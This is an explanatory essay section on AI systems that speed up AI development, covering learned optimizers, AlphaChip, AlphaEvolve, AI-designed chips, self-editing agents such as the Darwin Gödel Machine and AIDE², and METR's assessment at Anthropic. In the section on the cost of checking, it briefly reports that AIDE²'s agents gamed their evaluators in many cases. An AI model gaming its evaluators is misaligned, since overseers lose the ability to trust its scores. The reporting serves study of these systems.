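In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its learning rule determines what the system predicts about the future and how rewards change its behaviour, as well as the size of each step. People had designed the successful rules over several decades. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to serve as the rule instead. The network takes in a record of an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's predictions and choices. The outer loop trained this network on the experience of many agents playing many games, so that agents following its targets earned more reward.

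The learning rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on the Atari benchmark and also did well on games not used to discover it. Using a larger and more varied set of games produced a better rule. VeLO had succeeded mostly on tasks similar to its training tasks, so this transfer to new games is stronger evidence that machines can discover general learning rules. The loop is still open, because the agents trained with the rule play games and don't help discover the next rule. People also wrote the outer loop and chose the games.

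### Which optimizers large models use

MLCommons turned its benchmark into a competition called AlgoPerf and published the results in August 2024. The organisers timed each team's training method on the same hardware across a range of tasks. The winner of the track that allowed some tuning was a version of Shampoo, a hand-designed method from 2018, which trained networks 28% faster than a well-tuned relative of Adam. Schedule-Free AdamW, also hand-designed, won the track without tuning, beating the baseline by 8%. A 28% gain equals a little under three months of progress when efficiency triples every year.

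Muon, which Keller Jordan and others released in 2024, has had more influence on language models. While Adam treats each parameter separately, Muon adjusts a layer's whole matrix of proposed changes so that every direction in the matrix gets an update of similar strength, which amplifies directions that would otherwise barely move. It became known through contests to train a small language model quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a variant to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025.

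Learned optimizers now take very little compute to train. *Celo* (2025) describes one that took 24 GPU-hours, and Moudgil and colleagues trained its successor, Celo2, in only 4.5. That is some 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO took, although the chips differ. Metz and colleagues had predicted such a fall by analogy with architecture search, and in both cases it happened because people found better methods. Celo2 has the user set the learning rate, rescales the network's output to a standard size and adjusts whole matrices as Muon does. It was trained on images of 8 by 8 pixels, yet it stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and beat AdamW.

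The newest learned optimizers learn directly from hand-designed ones. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) first trained the optimizer network to copy the updates of an expert, AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifted the goal to reducing error so that it could improve on its teacher. They also saved the point in each run where the error was lowest and restarted some later runs from there, which gave the network more training on the late stages, where learned optimizers usually fail. With Muon as the teacher, their version of Celo2 did better than Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters but worse at 1.3 billion. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimizers such as Adam and Muon as the dominant choice in practice.

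## AI-designed chips and faster code for training AI

Training a neural network takes chips that do the arithmetic and code that divides the work among them, and AI systems have improved both. A faster chip or routine speeds up every model that uses it, including the successor to the model that designed it. The feedback loop that VeLO failed to close therefore closes almost automatically here, but its strength is an open question.

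### Chip layout as a game

A modern chip contains millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells, and up to hundreds of larger blocks, mostly memory, called macros. Engineers have to place the macros so that the wires between components are short and don't crowd each other, which can take weeks or months of trial and error. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place the macros. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

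AlphaChip treats placement as a one-player game. The network takes in the list of components, their connections and the positions filled so far, and puts one macro on a grid laid over the chip, then the next. After the last macro, a simpler program fills in the standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The layout then gets a reward,

*R* = −(wire length) − λ(congestion) − γ(density),

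where congestion measures how overcrowded the routes for wires are, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and people choose the weights λ and γ. Suppose both weights are 0.5. A layout with wire length 10, congestion 4 and density 6 scores −15. One with slightly longer wires, at 11, but congestion 2 and density 4 scores −14 and wins. The reward is a quick estimate, because a full evaluation with commercial software takes hours.

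The network learns from these rewards much as Zoph and Le's controller did, but it starts each new chip with what it learned on earlier ones. AlphaChip is therefore one of the few programs in this history that got better with experience from one project to the next. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used the method for blocks in several generations of its TPUs. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked at Google, described the method's performance as "superhuman" in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*. They improved the method by replacing the spring program with a better placement tool that people had written.

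### The dispute over baselines

Chip designers have long used simulated annealing for the same job. The program repeatedly makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. It also keeps some that worsen the score, which helps it escape dead ends, but it accepts fewer of these over time. The 2021 paper reported that AlphaChip beat this method.

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method from its public code and published description, and compared it with a stronger version of annealing than Google had used. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) describes this version, which had two kinds of move that Google's lacked and started from sensible layouts, such as macros arranged in a spiral around the edge of the chip. In the group's earlier work, 320 copies of annealing ran in parallel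 for 12.5 hours, or 4,000 hours of computing in all. The group found that annealing generally matched or beat the learned method, and that commercial software often did too. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells such software, collected these and other objections in *The False Dawn* (2023). He also complained that Google had not released the data outsiders would need to repeat its results.

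Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier chips, used far less computation than the original work, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technology.

The complaint about skipped training is serious, since learning from earlier chips was the method's main selling point. But Google's best evidence comes from its own TPU blocks, which nobody else can test. Its engineers' continued use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than well-tuned annealing would have produced. Architecture search had the same problem when compared with random search. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip's gains are shorter wires in some blocks of a chip and faster work at one stage of its design.

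### Shortcuts in arithmetic and sorting

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices in 49 instead of 64. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for such methods as another one-player game, in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It reduced the 4×4 case to 47, though only for binary arithmetic. When DeepMind instead rewarded speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones.

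AlphaDev (2023), also from DeepMind, built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster. A widely used C++ library adopted them, so they run on computers around the world. But training a neural network involves very little sorting, so AlphaDev did almost nothing to speed up the training of later AI systems.

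The theory of matrix multiplication, which concerns how the work grows with the size of the matrices, has since advanced. If multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations, the schoolbook method gives ω = 3 and Strassen's about 2.81. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an August 2026 attempt in which an AI system repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for better bounds on ω. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, and a separate check in exact arithmetic guarded against rounding errors. Three months later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

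For two matrices with a thousand rows and columns, *n*³ is a billion and *n*^2.25 is under six million. But these figures leave out a constant multiplier, which was so large in earlier record-setting methods that they were useless for matrices of any practical size. So far, the savings in AI training have come from arranging ordinary multiplication better on the chip.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaTensor needed a network trained only for matrix multiplication. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with AlphaEvolve, which gets its knowledge from general language models and can therefore work on any problem that one program can solve and another can score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system with results from Google's own data centres.

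A person supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually unoptimized program, and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. Gemini Flash, which is quick and cheap, tries many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
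4. Correct programs with high scores go into a database, from which the next prompts draw.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary techniques that preserve variety, such as separate populations or keeping the best program of each length. Keeping only the top scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. The cycle resembles AutoML-Zero's, except that a language model proposes the changes instead of random mutation.

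People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Lenat had a similar difficulty with the Traveller rules, since a system that optimizes a score will find whatever solutions the score permits, including ones its users didn't intend.

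Chips multiply large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best way to split them depends on the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a tiling that sped up an important routine, or kernel, by 23%, using only measured running times and no description of the hardware. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Kernel work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula scores how well a job fits each machine, and it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. On GPUs, AlphaEvolve sped up one version of attention, the operation that relates words to each other in a transformer, by up to 32.5%. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices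 of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method requires.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the new circuit was part of the next generation of TPUs. Dean described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one-year results for AlphaEvolve* reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to improve the rules for what a chip keeps in its fast memory, a job that can take people months.

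### How much sooner the next AlphaEvolve arrives

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and sped up Gemini's training, so the feedback loop is real. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* quotes the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov as saying that a 23% improvement in the kernel's running time produced a 1% saving overall. The kernel therefore accounted for about 4% of training time (1/23), or a little over 5% if the 23% refers to speed. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved only that 4 or 5%.

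If training a new Gemini used to take 100 days, it now takes 99, so the next AlphaEvolve arrives one day sooner. Google could instead keep the 100 days and do about 1% more training. Algorithmic progress is about threefold a year, and at that rate the field gains 1% in about three days. The data-centre saving of 0.7% is of similar size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and at those rates total computing power grows by 0.7% in roughly two days.

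Suppose that a model with 1% more effective training is 1% better at finding savings. The first AlphaEvolve saved 1%, so the next one would save 1.01%. The extra 0.01% saves about 14 minutes on a 100-day run. Since a 1% improvement brings a further 0.01%, the feedback factor *f* is 0.01, and all later rounds together raise the original gain from 1% to 1.0101%.

The calculation depends on two quantities. The yield is how much a round of search improves the training of the next model. The response is the percentage by which the search becomes more productive when the model behind it has 1% more effective training. For small changes, *f* is roughly the product of the two.

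| Yield per round | Response | *f* | Total gain, relative to the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | no limit |

A yield of 1% is arguably too low, because it ignores the engineers' time. Suppose kernel work is 2% of the effort behind a new model and now goes seven times as fast, as it would if weeks of work took days. By Amdahl's law, that speeds up the whole effort by 1.7%, which is more than the saving in training time. Adding the data-centre gain brings the total yield to about 3.4%, which still gives an *f* of only 0.03 with a response of 1.

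The response could be well above 1, because a slightly stronger model may find large savings in a kernel where a weaker model, unable to understand the code, found none. But with a yield of 3.4%, *f* reaches 1 only if the response is about 29. The yield should also fall as search uses up the easy savings in a kernel, unless AlphaEvolve keeps moving to new targets, as it did in 2026. AlphaEvolve can still improve quickly from year to year because Gemini does, but very little of Gemini's improvement comes from AlphaEvolve.

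### Language models as chip designers in 2026

By 2026 language models were also redesigning circuits. Engineers describe a circuit in code called RTL, which other software turns into a physical layout. They judge the result by its power use, performance and area. A smaller circuit leaves room for more computing units on the same chip.

In June, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it designed with Broadcom, and said that its own models had sped up parts of the work. The chip went from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Tom's Hardware) gives the usual time as one and a half to two years, but notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing its own logic from chip to chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from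 the first hiring to tape-out, so the nine months leave out some preparation. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the time saved is due to AI.

The figures for the circuits are firmer. OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on November 18, 2026. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of that document, reports that the models' changes shrank the logic in Jalapeño's vector units by about 13% and in its matrix units by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

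OpenAI's models also rewrote RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, for AMD. The changes improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on some blocks of AMD's flagship GPU that its engineers had already heavily optimized. OpenAI said the work took under five months and would normally take about a year. AMD included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture. Gains on blocks of its next flagship CPU were in the single-digit percentages.

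According to the same summary, gains in one block don't carry over in full to a whole chip. If vector and matrix units filled a third of Jalapeño's logic area, for example, shrinking them by 10–13% would free about 4% of that area. If a whole GPU did deliver 14% more computing power per dollar, that would equal about four months of the usual 1.5-fold yearly growth.

A third set of results is more relevant to feedback because it shows how much chip design improves when the model does. OpenAI scored several of its models on two small open-source processors, in 9,881 runs. At making an existing design faster, GPT-6.2 Astra's average score on one of the processors was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. AlphaGo's tuner, by contrast, gained nothing from a stronger AlphaGo. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification, but OpenAI cautioned that in those runs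 they could leave out features a real product needs. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds similar variation across the field, with some tests using textbook circuits that researchers have deliberately made worse and others using industrial design software, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

The chip's software improves faster than the chip itself. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took a fifth of the running time, the whole model would run about 7–10% faster. OpenAI's models also helped engineers get three unplanned models running well on Jalapeño within two months.

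OpenAI calls the overall process a flywheel. Better infrastructure makes training and serving cheaper, which leads to better models and products, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Much of this loop depends on customers and investment, which can speed up progress without raising *f*. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI depends on Nvidia and others for that. Jalapeño could still help with research by making it cheaper to use AI agents that write code and run experiments.

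The wait between rounds of improvement is long. OpenAI's models began working on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, and the company planned to start deploying the chip at the end of 2026. A circuit improvement from the start of the project would therefore reach the data centre nearly two years later, after several newer models had replaced the one that proposed it.

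## Agents that rewrite their own code

A program can edit its own source code in minutes and run the new version immediately, while a better circuit can take nearly two years to reach a data centre. But edits can do harm, and Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its control loops only ever introduced bugs. A self-editing program therefore needs a way to reject harmful changes, either by proving in advance that a change helps or by testing it on a copy.

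### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one part that deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The first part need not be very good at its job. The second works from axioms in formal logic that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

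The proof searcher generates proposed rewrites, each paired with a proof. It stops when it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

The machine has to prove that a rewrite beats waiting for a better one, because leaving the code alone includes continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105, but another hour of searching would raise it to 120, even after accounting for the time spent. The machine can't prove that the rewrite beats waiting, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

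The same condition kept the machine theoretical. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some useful rewrites however long it searches. A much larger practical obstacle is that a real machine can only use improvements it can prove with limited time and memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Proving that even this seemingly obvious improvement helps would require predicting how a language model with billions of parameters responds to the tool, and a tool made for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

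Schmidhuber's theorem also doesn't limit how small each gain can be or how long the next proof can take, so even a working Gödel machine could have a feedback factor well below 1.

### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber had already tried testing self-modifications in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm, as Ren and colleagues describe it, let a program modify itself and undid the changes that did not lead to faster long-term gains in reward. Programs of that time had to search through low-level code or raw network parameters, where very few changes are useful. Lenat had run into the same problem when AM's definitions grew long. Language models have since made useful changes easier to find, as they did in AutoML.

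Most of the recent systems leave the language model unchanged and edit its scaffold, the code around it that contains its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several, including Gödel Agent, which patches its own code as it runs, and SICA, a coding agent that uses its best-scoring version to edit the code for the next one.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on its own text if something can score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver *I* by its average result on a set of tasks *D*:

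*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

Here *s* is the starting solution to a task, *u* scores solutions, and *L* is the language model. Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

For example, an improver whose solutions score 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks has a score of 70%. If it writes a version of itself that scores 75%, that version runs the next round.

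The main task was a puzzle in which a program has to label new ten-bit strings based on labeled examples. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and other search methods. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improvers worse.

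Zelikman and colleagues then tested one improver from the fourth round on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the original on all five, averaging 62% against 41%. The gains ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic puzzle.

This result shows that the improver got better at improving other programs. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, that does not necessarily mean it also got better at improving improvers. Testing that would have required a second series of runs in which the original improver did all the rewriting, which neither of their two baselines did. They also did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

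### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
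3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where α is the fraction of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. Weak agents sometimes lead to strong ones, and the line that produced the best agent included two drops in score.

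Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on fixing real issues in software projects (SWE-bench Verified) and writing short programs in several languages (Polyglot). The best agents solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2%. Among other changes, the agents had written an editing tool that could replace a single passage, and had started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. The SWE-bench score roughly matched that of the best open-source agent designed by people but was below those of the best closed agents. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the language models stayed frozen throughout.

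The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had become better at editing by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing.

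| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer always edits itself, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points with the full system and by 19 points when the original agent did the editing, so better editors seem to account for about 11 points of the gain. The full system also produced a working agent 51% of the time, compared with 33% with the original agent as editor.

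This is good evidence that the feedback factor *f* was above zero. If the gain was 19 points without feedback and 30 with it, then 1/(1 − *f*) is about 1.6 and *f* is about 0.4. The Polyglot scores give almost the same value. The true value is probably lower, because the full SWE-bench run cost about twice as much as the one with the fixed editor, which may explain part of the gap. Picking the best of 80 noisy scores also inflates results. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14% on both.

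### How to tell a better editor from a better worker

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents which solve more coding tasks are also better at editing themselves. This doesn't always hold, though it is plausible because self-editing is a coding task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. They therefore judged each agent by the combined results of all its descendants.

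Researchers could measure editing skill directly by having the original agent and the improved one each edit copies of the same third agent. Both editors would use the same language model, number of rounds and budget, including the cost of testing. The researchers would repeat this several times and score the edited agents on tasks that were not used to select them. If the copies edited by the improved agent gain more, it is the better editor, whatever its own score on the tasks.

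The result would also give an estimate of *f*. Suppose the improved agent is 10% better than the original, and the third agent's performance rises by 10% after one round of editing by the original and by 11% after one round by the improved agent. The estimate of *f* is then the extra 1% divided by the editor's 10% improvement, or 0.1. For *f* to reach 1, editing by the improved agent would have to raise performance by 20%.

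Small differences like this are expensive to detect. Three repeats of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 80 runs for each editor, or about $3.5 million in total at the $22,000 that one SWE-bench run cost.

### Making the editor editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into proposed changes, and the agents could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step part of the program that agents can edit. Each hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both of them. This matters most outside coding because, in the paper's example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at changing its own code.

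Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents on two jobs, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then gave these hyperagents a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved hyperagents produced better graders than the starting one did. When the researchers transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, they found that the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The improvements included a persistent memory and records of how earlier versions had performed, both useful for editing agents in any field.

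This comes closer than anything in STOP to the experiment described above, and it is direct evidence that a program got better at making improvements, not just at its original tasks. It doesn't show that the gains grow from round to round. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement, because the models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

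### AIDE²

On July 14, 2026, the company Weco AI announced what it called the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Its system, AIDE², had spent eight days rewriting an AI research agent without human help. Srikanth and colleagues, who built AIDE², described the run in full in a September paper.

AIDE² has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent gets a fixed budget to improve code for three kinds of task: training machine learning models, writing heuristics for difficult optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It sees one set of scores while it works, but a hidden set determines its grade. A rewritten inner agent replaces the current one only if its average grade is higher.

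Over the eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The inner agent learned to switch between several strategies when progress stalled, and to summarise its history instead of putting all of it into every prompt. On two benchmarks the summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for trying out solutions.

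Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 rewrites | After 85 rewrites | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
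| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent was clearly better than the production agent on ALE-Bench. It was well ahead on WeatherBench 2, where the production agent's results varied widely between runs, and about level on the other two benchmarks. Most of the improvement had come by the 47th rewrite. Accepted rewrites did not come faster over time. The first two came within six steps, and the rest were 8 to 22 steps apart. This looks more like a one-time gain than a process in which each improvement speeds up the next.

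The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) described the run as beating two years of hand-tuning in about a hundredth of the time. However, the outer agent that wrote every rewrite was that same hand-tuned production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, so the eight-day run built on the earlier two years of work. The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run while the inner agent changed seven times, so the improvements could not speed up the next round.

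Srikanth and colleagues addressed this with an "ignition test," in which the production agent and the agent from step 47 each spent 50 rounds improving a copy of the step-47 agent. Over three runs each, the average grade was 0.782 with the production agent as editor and 0.780 with the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the production agent.

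They judged the test inconclusive. The main run had ended at 0.778, almost the same grade, which suggests that all of these runs were approaching a ceiling set by the tasks or by the inner agent's fixed model, Gemini 3 Flash. In that case, the speed of improvement would be more informative than the final grade, and the improved agent's apparent lead in speed is worth testing with more runs, since three are too few to confirm it.

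### The cost of checking

All of these systems have to test every candidate, and testing takes most of the money. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About half of its 80 agents could still edit code and went on to this test, which accounted for about $14,000 of the $22,000 total. Even if proposing changes had been free, the same budget would have paid for only about 1.5 times as many rounds. Testing a rewrite also cost far more than writing it in AIDE², so Srikanth and colleagues ran the inner agent on a cheaper model than the outer one.

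A better editor could still help by producing fewer rewrites that fail testing. AIDE² accepted only 7 of the 99 rewrites it tested. If an improved editor had produced twice as many acceptable rewrites, each with the same gain, the total gain would have doubled without any more tests.

Cheaper checks can be too noisy to separate real improvements from luck. Several of AIDE²'s rejected rewrites scored within 0.007 of the current version, less than the usual variation between runs. If a change is accepted because of a lucky score, every later candidate has to build on it and beat that inflated score. Narrow tests can also mislead. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the scores the agent could see but lost on the hidden ones. Agents can also game their evaluators, although AIDE²'s agents did so less as the run went on, in 55% of cases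 at the start and 32% at the end.

Chen and colleagues found that the same pattern holds across the field, with self-improvement working best where the evaluator is most reliable, as with formal proof checkers, and worst where a system judges its own work. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the wider difficulty the verifier gap. A coding test produces a result quickly, but the value of a new concept may only become clear once people have used it to solve problems that no existing test covers. Self-editing agents have so far worked on tasks with scoring rules written by people.

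### Training the model too

An agent that only edits its scaffold can't make its language model stronger, but a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With the same budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE²'s final scaffold scored 1858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting scaffold scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

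*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a system that trains the model as well. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University assembled 5,758 machine learning tasks with automatic scoring. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to draft, improve, debug and combine programs, rewarding it when the programs scored well. With the same scaffold, the model's average medal rate on MLE-Bench's contests rose from 39.4% to 60.6%.

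The trained model is therefore better at building machine learning systems, which is much closer to making a successor than fixing software issues. But the team tested it on contests and scientific problems, and did not use it to train another model. They wrote that recursive self-improvement needs a stronger and sustained loop. Researchers could apply the ignition test here too, by having the original model and the trained one each run the training of a new model with the same computing power, then comparing the results.

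## Language models doing AI research at the frontier laboratories, 2025–2026

The companies that build the largest language models use each one to help build the next, which the Frontis-MA1 team did not attempt. AlphaEvolve had done this for a small part of Gemini's training. In 2026 staff at Anthropic were using Claude throughout their research and engineering. An outside evaluator measured faster progress there and credited most of it to AI, and no earlier program had produced a comparable result.

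### Code, tests and opinion polls

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. Its success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are the company's own unaudited figures. A 52-fold gain on one test is also weak evidence of a large overall speedup, since AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

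The most quoted figure is that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if a line of code were still worth as much as before. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's overall output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

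Surveys have their own problems, one being that people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. People spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) also judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

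### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is how fast the models improve. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, with access that no outside group had been given before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

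Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR added that a factor near 1.3 or near 3 would not have surprised it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

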